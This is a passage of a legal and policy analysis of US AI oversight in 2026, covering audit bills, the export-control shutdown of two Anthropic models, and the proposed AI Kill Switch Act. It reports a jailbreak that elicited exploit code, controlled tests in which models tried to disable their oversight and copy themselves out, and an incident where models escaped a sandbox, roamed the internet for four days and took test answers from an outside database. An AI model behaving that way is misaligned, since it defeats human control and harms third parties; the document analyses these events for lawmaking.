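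If a verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could order the developer to suspend or restrict the model, with or without a referral. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing at the department, but no court could review the order before it became final, except on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional.

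A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on new findings. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring ten years in prison. The order would normally extend to fine-tuned copies of the model. It would also bind anyone who knew about it and helped the developer continue, so AWS probably could not keep the insurer's assistant running.

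### Whether federal law should replace the state laws

The July text would prevent states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. Because the clause bars enforcement as well as adoption, it would probably block the Illinois audit law, though a state could argue that an existing duty isn't new.

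The case for a single federal rule is that developers usually offer the same model in every state, and preparing several versions of the same report adds little safety. But the clause would displace state requirements that the bill does not replace. It would apply as soon as the bill became law, while the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up incident reporting and the first federal audits would not be due for at least a year. The clause also covers AI developers of every size, so a state could not require a catastrophic-risk audit of a company too small to need a federal one.

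Trahan was reworking the bill in November, according to a Politico report that *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarizes. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also widen the duty to report incidents and impose new disclosures and audits on developers that use AI to build its own successors largely without people (recursive self-improvement). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. Unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress begins in January, so she would probably have to reintroduce hers, in a House that Democrats will control.

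### Voluntary access and embedded evaluators

In the meantime, federal oversight depends largely on developers' voluntary cooperation. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 concerned voluntary access to models before release. Testing at that stage is especially useful for open-weight models, because the developer can still keep the weights private. But an executive order directs federal agencies, and imposing a new duty on private companies generally takes a statute, so a developer that disliked the terms could decline and release its model anyway.

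On September 29 Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is not legally enforceable, but an audit might be enforced indirectly, through a claim for deceiving customers, if a company advertised its compliance and then ignored the accord.

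Trump had said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On October 4 he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, Gizmodo reported. The force has 120 days to produce a report, which would be due at the start of February 2027 if the period began with Clayton's appointment.

The companies' most ambitious promise is to let outside evaluators work inside them. Amodei committed Anthropic to this on September 12, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator could examine models that a company uses only internally, and might notice a problem in the week it appeared instead of at the next yearly audit. However, a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can limit what they see or ask them to leave. Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff for months may also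 come to share the staff's assumptions.

### What an audit says about the next version

An audit's relevance to the next version of a model depends on what the auditor examined. Findings about a company's habits, such as whether managers overrule its safety team, probably hold for a while, because the same people will release the next model. Findings about a model's behavior become outdated sooner, because retraining can add an ability or make the model less likely to refuse requests it used to refuse.

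A change outside the weights can matter as much as a change to the weights. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so a test of what that model can do would apply to both. But a test of how well Fable's classifiers block dangerous requests would provide almost no information about Mythos.

Yearly audits can't keep up with frequent releases. A developer that updated its model every two months would release six versions between audits. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by requiring a verifier to send a supplemental report within seven days of deciding that a change to a model has invalidated an earlier finding, but the verifier would first have to learn of the change.

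Developers would also have to publish a new report for a new model or a "substantial modification". The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. Retraining that left the product looking the same might not count, although the Under Secretary would write the detailed criteria.

### What happens after a bad report

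The main argument that audits are pointless without a remedy is that developers can ignore the findings. If an auditor reports that a developer skipped half of its safety tests and nobody can act on the report, the developer can carry on as before, and its customers may even feel safer because an audit took place. This argument applies fully to a voluntary audit that the company keeps to itself.

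The FRONTIER Act would provide a remedy in some cases. Large developers would have to comply with their own frameworks, and a violation could cost up to $1 million a day. A year of maximum fines, $365 million, is about a fifth of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as very large, but less than 1 percent for one that earns $40 billion a year. A developer could also weaken its framework and publish a justification within 30 days, as long as it still met the government's minimum requirements.

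The bill is weaker when a developer follows its own framework but the verifier considers that framework inadequate. The developer would have to respond to the verifier's recommendations, but the bill sets no penalty for rejecting them. An emergency order would be possible only if there were an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless Commerce's regulations made some corrections mandatory, a verifier could find the same precautions inadequate every six months for years, and no one could require better ones.

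Supporters of disclosure can reply that a report may change a company's behavior without an order from a regulator. In court, an audit that warned of a weakness could help an injured person show that the developer knew about it, while a clean audit can help the developer. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early draft of the California bill would have gone further by presuming that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit performed to the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. The final rule is probably better, because a presumption would have given developers a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

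Insurers could ask for an audit before covering a developer, and charge more if the findings were bad. Directors who had received a signed warning would find it harder to claim ignorance later. Customers could move to a competitor, and journalists could compare one year's report with the next. All of this depends on people seeing enough of the report to understand it. The FRONTIER Act would let developers redact the public version to protect trade secrets and security, and they may remove the details of a serious weakness.

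These pressures are likely to work best against harms that are frequent and affordable to compensate, because courts and insurers can learn from each case and adjust. They are less suited to the catastrophes these laws mainly address. A lawsuit comes after the damage, and an insurer will normally cap what it pays. A developer worth $20 billion also has no more financial reason to avoid a $100 billion disaster than a $20 billion one, since either would bankrupt it. For risks of that size, officials can use disclosures to decide where to look, but somebody still needs the authority to act on them before the harm occurs.

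## Shutdown under existing law: the export-control order of June 2026

In June 2026, no American statute specifically gave the government power to shut down an AI model. When officials decided that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were too risky to leave available to foreigners, the Commerce Department used export-control law, which until then had affected AI almost entirely through limits on advanced chips.

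### From the letter to the restart

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday, June 9. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a license before exporting either model to any country or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Lutnick justified the requirement by saying that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specifics.

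A person counts as foreign under these rules if they are neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore covered a French engineer in Paris, one on a work visa in Chicago, and some of Anthropic's own researchers. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address shows only roughly where a user is. With no license and about 90 minutes to comply, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

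It later changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect citizenship and nationality data, HSF Kramer notes. Americans might therefore be able to keep access under a future order of this kind if they first prove that they are American.

In a second letter on June 26, Lutnick found that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). Those organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees could use Mythos 5 again without a license, while Fable 5 remained offline. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first, presumably because Anthropic and the government knew exactly who would be using it.

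Lutnick withdrew the controls completely on June 30. In his announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited his department's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. Access to Fable 5 returned on July 1.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had trained a new classifier to block the reported weakness. It had also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them about significant jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick wrote that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026). Neither side published a list of conditions, so outsiders can't tell which of these promises, if any, Anthropic had to make before it could redeploy its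 models.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated one for Fable 5. Anthropic later named the partner as Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power.

Rozenshtein contrasts Anthropic's account with that of Sacks, who said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the weakness or pull the model. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a senior White House official called the controls "a last resort" and told Politico that the administration had first spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate.

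Anthropic said on June 12 that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the flaws it had seen the model find were minor and already known. On June 30 it added that in one case Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could produce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

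Anthropic's account of the severity is easier to check, because Anthropic named the models and the tasks. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had much to gain from the result. Matching the examples in Amazon's report also doesn't rule out that the technique would have produced something worse against other software.

The government has published no technical evidence for the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", S&P Global (2026) reported. When pressed on who had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers have tested both the new safeguards and those in place when the order arrived, and consider them extraordinarily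 strong. If so, the order is harder to explain, though strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw.

It is less clear whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem. Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic* cites Politico's report that Amodei defended the safeguards in a call that Friday and argued that a specific bypass was less dangerous than a broad one. That fits Sacks's claim that Amodei wouldn't pull the model, but it doesn't show that he refused to repair it. Anthropic repaired it within about two and a half weeks. The new classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, by Anthropic's count, and passes blocked requests to an older model. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

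### The export-control law behind the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licenses for exports of "items", meaning commodities, software and technology. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets the detailed rules in the Export Administration Regulations.

Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer in Boston shows a controlled chip design to an Indian colleague in the same office, that counts as an export to India.

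BIS normally lists controlled items and destinations in public rules, but it can also use an "is informed" letter to notify a single company privately that it now needs a license. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), BIS usually sends these letters to American exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, names particular Chinese customers, and often follows up with a public rule. The letter to Anthropic was unusual because it covered every foreign person.

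Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One, in the Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the regulations, allows an "is informed" letter when an item poses an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

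The military-intelligence provision gives the government a reason to keep Fable from a Chinese intelligence officer, but not from a dentist in Lyon. The department could best answer that intelligence officers don't sign up under their own names, and that if it required a license only for China, they would use accounts in other countries. That is a fair point about evasion, but the same reasoning would justify a worldwide ban on almost any online service that a foreign spy might find useful.

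On June 18 four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about the order (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that, as they read it, the statute requires before a technology can count as emerging. Kessler told the committee in July that "is informed" letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. His answer was about the letters in general and doesn't settle whether the department could classify a model as an emerging technology without that process.

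### Weights, outputs and remote use

Both provisions apply only if Anthropic was exporting something. That could have been the weights, the model's answers or the use of the model over the internet.

The weights are the easiest case. Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself", but the argument for controlling them still has gaps. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown points out that the letter never specified that item. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have put certain weights on the control list, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule. The regulations also exempt widely disseminated software, though that exemption seems to fit an open-weight model better than one whose weights have never left the company's servers.

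Even if the weights are controlled, the control would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, because customers of a hosted model never receive the weights. Rozenshtein notes that these employees include some of the researchers the company might need to fix the weakness.

The model's answers are a harder case. If Fable writes working code for a cyberattack, the reply is arguably information needed to use a controlled item, and the user has certainly received it. Rozenshtein thinks the definition could cover such a reply. But a lasagna recipe is not controlled technology on any reading, so the argument supports banning dangerous replies, not the whole model. To justify a total ban, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate dangerous replies from harmless ones, which is the issue in the dispute over the jailbreak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable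 an Export?* adds that the letter targeted the models themselves and didn't mention individual outputs.

That leaves remote use, which is how nearly everyone affected by the order used the models. Suppose one of the insurer's policyholders, the French engineer in Chicago, asks the chat assistant whether her policy covers a burst pipe. She gets a few sentences back and never sees the model's weights, source code or design. To call this an export, the department has to say that Anthropic "released" technology to her.

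BIS had said the opposite about similar services for years. In a 2014 opinion, it found no export of software when customers use a program in the cloud without downloading it. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) cautions that this opinion, like two earlier ones, was tied to particular facts. But a 2016 rule supports the same conclusion. BIS explained then that a release has to reveal the technology, and that theoretical or potential access isn't enough.

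The department could reply that access gradually reveals a model, as in distillation, where a rival sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay answers with an analogy from software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. An expert can work back from object code to source code with enough effort, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. The distillation argument has some force when a customer sends millions of systematic queries, but very little when a policyholder asks about a burst pipe.

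The House seems to have thought that the law needed changing, since it passed the *Remote Access Security Act* by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. The bill would add "remote access" to the Export Control Reform Act as a separate activity that the department can license. It covers a foreign person who uses a network to reach a controlled item from somewhere other than the item's physical location, if the Secretary finds that use of the item could pose a serious risk. It would cover the engineer in Chicago if the server were in Virginia and the Secretary had made that finding.

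The bill suggests, but doesn't prove, that the department lacked this power in June. Legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about existing law, and a House vote in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) provides stronger evidence, reporting that BIS had pushed for the bill, apparently because it believed it needed a new statute.

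The bill had still not cleared the Senate on November 17, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*, and will lapse in January unless the Senate acts. Without waiting for the bill, BIS has restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in data centers abroad under a rule in force since November 19. Eastland reported in early December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, that congressional leaders had agreed to add a separate bill, which also covers remote access to chips, to the annual defense package. Neither measure, as described, would make a conversation with Fable an export, but BIS interpreted its existing powers more broadly in the November rule than it once did.

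Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on June 15, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. The *Harvard Law Review* essay examined the letter's wording and was more skeptical. On these arguments, the order was probably lawful as applied to foreign employees who handled the weights, but its legal basis was weak for ordinary customers.

No court has ruled on the question. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Its customer Legion LegalTech, which has staff in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington on June 23 to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the court little to decide.

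### What the order left out

The seven questions for a control law also work for a single order.

| Question | The order of June 12 |
|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Anthropic alone |
| Who gives the order? | The Commerce Secretary, without other departments' formal approval |
| What is the trigger? | An "unacceptable risk" of diversion, with no published test for AI models |
| Which measures? | A license for every foreign person, for any use of either model |
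| How does the government check? | Easily in this case, since anyone could see that the models were off |
| What review? | An appeal inside the department at best, and courts on narrow grounds |
| What penalty? | Fines for each violation, and prison for willful ones |

The department hadn't published what would trigger such an order, so other developers couldn't tell whether they might receive one. The four House members asked whether rival models had the same capability and whether the department had tested them all against one standard. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict comparable models. Because the Pentagon was already in court with Anthropic, some observers suspected that the company was being punished, and without a standard the department had no easy way to show otherwise.

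The order also had no intermediate steps, although the department could have required a license only for listed countries or only for cybersecurity work. The June 26 letter shows that officials could set narrower restrictions once they had time to consider them.

The order applied "until further notice", with no date by which the department had to renew it or let it lapse. The FRONTIER Act, by comparison, would limit a provisional order to 45 days. The House members asked what would end the restriction and who would decide, but neither answer was in any public rule.

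Courts can review such orders, but only on limited grounds. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the general statute that lets courts strike down arbitrary agency action. A challenger therefore has to argue that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic's main complaint, that the department misjudged the evidence, is not sufficient grounds.

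The penalties help explain why Anthropic did more than the letter required. A civil fine can exceed $300,000 per violation. If BIS counted each of 100,000 foreign users as one violation, the maximum would be over $30 billion. BIS would be very unlikely to seek a fine of that size, but a company with 90 minutes to decide has good reason to disconnect too many people rather than too few.

### Other existing powers to stop a system

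The department could use export law more openly. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could define the technical features that concern it and publish a control in a holding category for items not yet on the main list. Every developer would then know the threshold, but it would remain uncertain whether remote use is an export.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury Department has already used it to stop companies from providing some cloud services to Russia, so remote use is less of an obstacle. But the Act exempts "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify. It also requires a foreign interest, which makes it a poor tool against a system doing damage at home. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed"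 letter.

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 goes further. If the president proclaims a state or threat of war, he may close facilities for wire communication or put them under government control, with compensation for the owners. A data center sends a model's answers over wires, so a president might try to use the section against an AI service. The operator could object that running a model is computing, not communication, and that Congress wrote the section for telegraph and telephone networks. Closing a data center would also cut off its other customers, possibly including a hospital.

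The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, can have a model permanently deleted rather than just shut down. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo app that had trained facial recognition on its users' pictures without proper consent, and the company had to delete the resulting models as well as the pictures. The commission has since obtained similar terms from other companies. These cases depend on an unfair or deceptive practice, such as misleading users about their data, and a model can be dangerous without any such practice. Deletion is therefore a plausible remedy for a model that a company should never have trained, but because these cases tend to follow long investigations, an order would come far too late to interrupt an attack.

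### Narrower remedies and the case for speed

*Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado's commentary for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, proposes that the government begin with the procedure that software companies already use for security flaws. Officials would describe the jailbreak to the developer in confidence, and the developer would have a fixed period to patch it and prove that the patch worked. If that failed, officials could require extra safeguards on the dangerous function or restrict the model to vetted users. A global shutdown would be the last resort, unless there was a credible risk of catastrophe. The company would get written notice, a chance to respond and a way to appeal.

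Maldonado's best evidence is that the settlement restored Mythos 5 to roughly 100 vetted institutions while the wider ban continued. That arrangement suits a product with few customers better than one with hundreds of millions. A closer match for Fable would have been sending every cybersecurity question to an older model until the patch was ready. This would probably have been quicker than building a nationality check, because Anthropic already controlled which requests its classifiers blocked. It would also have kept the policyholder's assistant running.

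Maldonado also wants officials to show, before restricting a hosted American model, that open-weight or foreign systems don't already offer the same capability. This requirement would prevent bans that only push users to a model nobody can switch off. But if two companies launched equally dangerous models a week apart, the second could also argue against restriction on the grounds that the first had already made the capability available.

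A procedure like this needs an agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would score low on at least the first two. But a company that scores its own weaknesses will be tempted to be lenient, so officials or someone independent would need to do the scoring.

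The government's case for acting fast is that a jailbreak is just text, which anyone who learns it can share in minutes, while a public rulemaking would take months and show attackers where to look. The administration says it made a request before issuing the order. A mistaken shutdown is also easier to reverse than a successful attack on a power grid, and Lutnick reversed this one after 18 days.

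The shutdown also harmed security, because defenders use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to IAPP. British lawmakers said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable when it was shut down. Maldonado expects careful buyers to split their work among several suppliers in future.

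Kessler defended the letter as a deterrent. He told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process for showing new models to the government. Mayer Brown reports that, on the day of the second letter, another developer limited the launch of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. The June order didn't bind that company, but it probably made the request harder to refuse.

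The need for speed can justify a first order that lasts a few days and rests on evidence no outsider has checked, but it doesn't explain why this order had no end date. Within a week, officials could have told Anthropic in writing what they had found, what fix they would accept and when they would review the matter again, without helping an attacker.

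## Shutdown under a purpose-built law: the AI Kill Switch Act

In June the government stopped Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with an order issued under a power that Congress had written for exports. LawAI, a legal research institute, argued that even if officials had good reason to act, they had improvised with powers that may not have suited the task and had given the company no due process. It called for legislation to fix this as soon as possible. Six weeks after the order, Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, which would create a power specifically for shutting down AI systems.

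The bill before the U.S. Congress would add one section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002. Companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop their AI systems, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it after certain incidents. The Secretary would act through the director of the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend computer networks.

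### Which systems and companies the bill covers

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The FRONTIER Act sets its threshold in arithmetic operations instead. If a cloud provider charges $2.50 an hour for a chip that completes 400 trillion useful operations a second, $100 million buys about 5.8 × 10^25 operations, a little more than half of that threshold.

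The bill sets its threshold in dollars, so if the hourly price of computing fell by half, a new model would have to need twice as much computing to train before the law applied to it. The bill also doesn't specify whether to use the price at the time of training or the current price. If it is the current price, a model could stop being covered as chips got cheaper, even though its capabilities hadn't changed.

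The bill would cover only a company that operates the system or a product incorporating it, offers the system to others, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. In the insurer's case, it would cover AWS, as the operator on Bedrock, if AWS earned that much from Claude. The insurer is unlikely to earn $500 million from a chat assistant, but an order to AWS would stop the assistant anyway.

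The revenue condition has a drafting problem. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so the model earned nothing in 2025. If each model counts as a separate technology, the law would not have applied to Fable 5 in 2026, and it would not cover any new model until the year after that model first earned $500 million. A court would probably avoid that result by counting a company's large models together, since Congress would hardly want to exempt the newest ones.

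CISA could also solve the problem itself, because it would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. It would have to consider the burden on small businesses, what the systems can do, and how companies make their weights available. The FRONTIER Act would let officials only raise its thresholds, whereas CISA could raise or lower these. That makes the law easier to keep current but harder for companies to predict. Purely personal, academic or non-commercial use would stay exempt. On the current wording, a model that a company keeps for its own staff would also be exempt. This is one of several gaps that an operator could exploit by changing its business.

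### What a company must be able to do

CISA would also have 90 days to write a rule requiring each company to maintain four abilities:

- to stop inference, so that the model no longer produces anything;
- to end users' access to the system;
- to suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as posing a risk;
- to shut the system down.

Suspending a pattern of use would have been a narrower response in June, when the worry was about requests to find and exploit software flaws.

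Ninety days is very little time to issue a federal rule, because agencies normally publish a draft and consider comments first. The emergency power doesn't depend on the rule, so the Secretary might be able to order a shutdown before companies are required to be able to carry one out.

When writing the rule, the Secretary must also consider a graduated framework, with measures that match the severity and immediacy of the risk. Whether the Secretary adopts one would matter a great deal to the insurer's policyholders.

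| Measure | What a policyholder would probably notice |
|---|---|
| Slow inference or cut computing capacity | Slower answers, or a queue at busy times |
| Disable one capability | The assistant explains the policy but can no longer file a claim |
| Move to an earlier version | Answers continue, perhaps less accurate ones |
| Suspend the system | No assistant until the operator restores it |
| Shut the system down | No assistant until the insurer rebuilds it on another model |

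The Secretary only has to consider this framework, along with the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. CISA could therefore write a rule that requires the four basic abilities and nothing more detailed. The Act also doesn't require companies to rehearse a shutdown, though CISA could add drills to the rule. The agency would also publish voluntary standards on how to shut a system down, due 180 days after enactment, three months after the binding rule is due.

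### What has to happen before an order

The Secretary may issue an order after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". The Secretary has to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence first but doesn't need their agreement. There are four kinds of covered incident:

- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down, or interference with one.
- Conduct by the system that its developer or operator didn't intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
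- Concealment by the system of one of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- Loss of control, which the bill defines as the system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Examples include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without permission, and gaining unauthorized access to its own weights.

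Only the second kind requires any harm, and its thresholds are well below the 50 casualties or $1 billion in the Illinois law. The Secretary could therefore issue an order early. For example, if a system hid its activity from the operator's monitoring software, the Secretary could act the same day, before anyone was hurt.

But the Secretary could not act on a danger alone. Suppose a company discovers that its model gives accurate instructions for making a nerve agent, and that its filters no longer stop users from getting them. If nobody has used the instructions yet, none of the four incidents has happened. The bill mentions "a credible risk of a covered incident" only in the list of things to consider when writing the rule. CISA could use that clause to require companies to be able to respond to a risk, but the clause gives the Secretary no express power to make them respond.

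The Secretary's power to identify risky accounts and patterns of use is a partial exception, because the company would have to be able to suspend whatever the Secretary identified. The department might argue that Congress would not have given it this power if companies could ignore what it identified. But the text requires only the ability to suspend, and Congress put the power to give orders in a separate clause with its own trigger, so the company would probably win.

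The definition of loss of control creates the opposite problem, because it sets no minimum severity. For example, an insurer's assistant that keeps steering policyholders toward a premium plan, when it was meant only to answer questions, is pursuing an unintended goal. A Secretary looking for a pretext could find one like this in almost any large deployment, although such a minor incident is unlikely to lead to the shutdown of a frontier model, and the bill requires any order to be proportionate to the incident.

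None of the four counts if it happens during "red-teaming" (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses) or other structured testing. Without this exemption, companies would have good reason to test less, because a bad result could take their product offline. But much of the evidence for these dangers comes from tests. In the press release from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, a supporter from the advocacy group FLI cites controlled tests in which advanced models tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Under the bill, such a result could not lead to an order until the system did something similar in real use.

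### After the order

A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the automatic records of what the system did. Investigators need the weights to reproduce the model's behavior, and the company needs them to restart the model if the order proves to be a mistake. The Federal Trade Commission's deletion orders, by contrast, require companies to destroy models. But keeping the weights means a dangerous model still exists and someone could steal it.

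The company must also notify the system's operators and users, as far as practicable. An hour's notice might give the insurer enough time to replace the chat window with a phone number.

The company then has to confirm that it has carried out the order, and the Secretary has to verify this through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review, which is much stronger than accepting a letter. In the insurer's case, the inspectors could also go to AWS, which the FRONTIER Act's auditors could not do. Strictly, the Secretary's duty to check begins only once the company confirms. If it never did, the Secretary could still open an investigation and subpoena documents and testimony.

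The company has 48 hours after receiving the order to ask the Secretary to reconsider it. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and failing to answer counts as a refusal. The process takes at most seven days, and the order stays in force throughout.

The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, apparently without asking for reconsideration first. The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule and doesn't address whether the judges could suspend the order in the meantime, though federal appeals courts generally can. Unlike the Export Control Reform Act, the bill doesn't exempt decisions from the general statute against arbitrary agency action, so a company could presumably argue that the Secretary had misread the evidence. Anthropic could not make that argument in June.

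The bill also repeats the June order's worst fault. An order under the bill would have no end date, and the Secretary would never have to renew it. A company that repaired its model in the third week would be well past the 48-hour window for asking the Secretary to reconsider. It could still petition the D.C. Circuit until the sixtieth day, but the judges would be reviewing the original order and might not treat a later repair as a reason to overturn it. After the sixtieth day, the bill provides no procedure for getting the order lifted. The Secretary would have to report to Congress on the incident and the measures, but the bill sets no deadline for that report.

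### The fines compared with a laboratory's revenue

A company that breaks the ordinary rules, for example by having no working means of shutdown, could owe up to $2 million a day. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day. In both cases the Secretary must first give notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

The larger fine, $20 million a day, is almost 15 times the daily revenue of the smallest company the bill covers, which takes in $500 million a year from its system, or about $1.4 million a day. A laboratory with revenue of $40 billion a year takes in about $110 million a day, so the fine would be about 18 percent of its revenue. The fine exceeds total revenue only for companies that take in less than $7.3 billion a year. If the model in question brought in more than $20 million a day, paying the fine could be cheaper than shutting the model down.

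A large laboratory would still be unlikely to just pay the fine and keep disobeying. The Secretary could ask the Attorney General to sue, and a court could order the company to comply. If the company ignored that order, a judge could hold it in contempt, raise the fines and jail the people responsible. The bill itself, unlike the FRONTIER Act, has no prison terms.

A clause on minor violations could weaken enforcement more than the size of the fines. A violation caused by a technical defect would not count if the company corrected the defect within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for a broken reporting form. But if a company's shutdown tool failed during an emergency because of a software bug, and engineers fixed the bug four weeks later, the company could argue from the text that it had not violated the law. Congress could easily exclude emergency orders from the clause.

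### The bill applied to the events of 2026

Lieu's office said the bill addresses the problems behind the Hugging Face breach and the June order. But the text he posted has a drafting date of July 13, and OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach on July 21, according to Nairametrics. Most of the definitions were therefore probably in place before the sponsors knew what had happened, which would explain why the definitions fit the breach poorly.

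The op-ed *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the breach in more detail. OpenAI was testing its models in a closed sandbox with only enough internet access to download software tools. The models used a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the open internet, where they operated unchecked for four days. They got into at least four publicly available services with exposed logins on the way to Hugging Face, and also targeted a customer of another AI company. They reached solutions to the test in Hugging Face's production database.

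OpenAI could argue that all of this took place during structured testing. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the company described an internal evaluation that prompts models to attempt advanced exploitation. The department could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that a sandbox no longer controls models that have escaped from it. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. The department's better argument is that Congress would exclude tests so that companies can provoke dangerous behavior safely, and a break-in at an outside company defeats that purpose.

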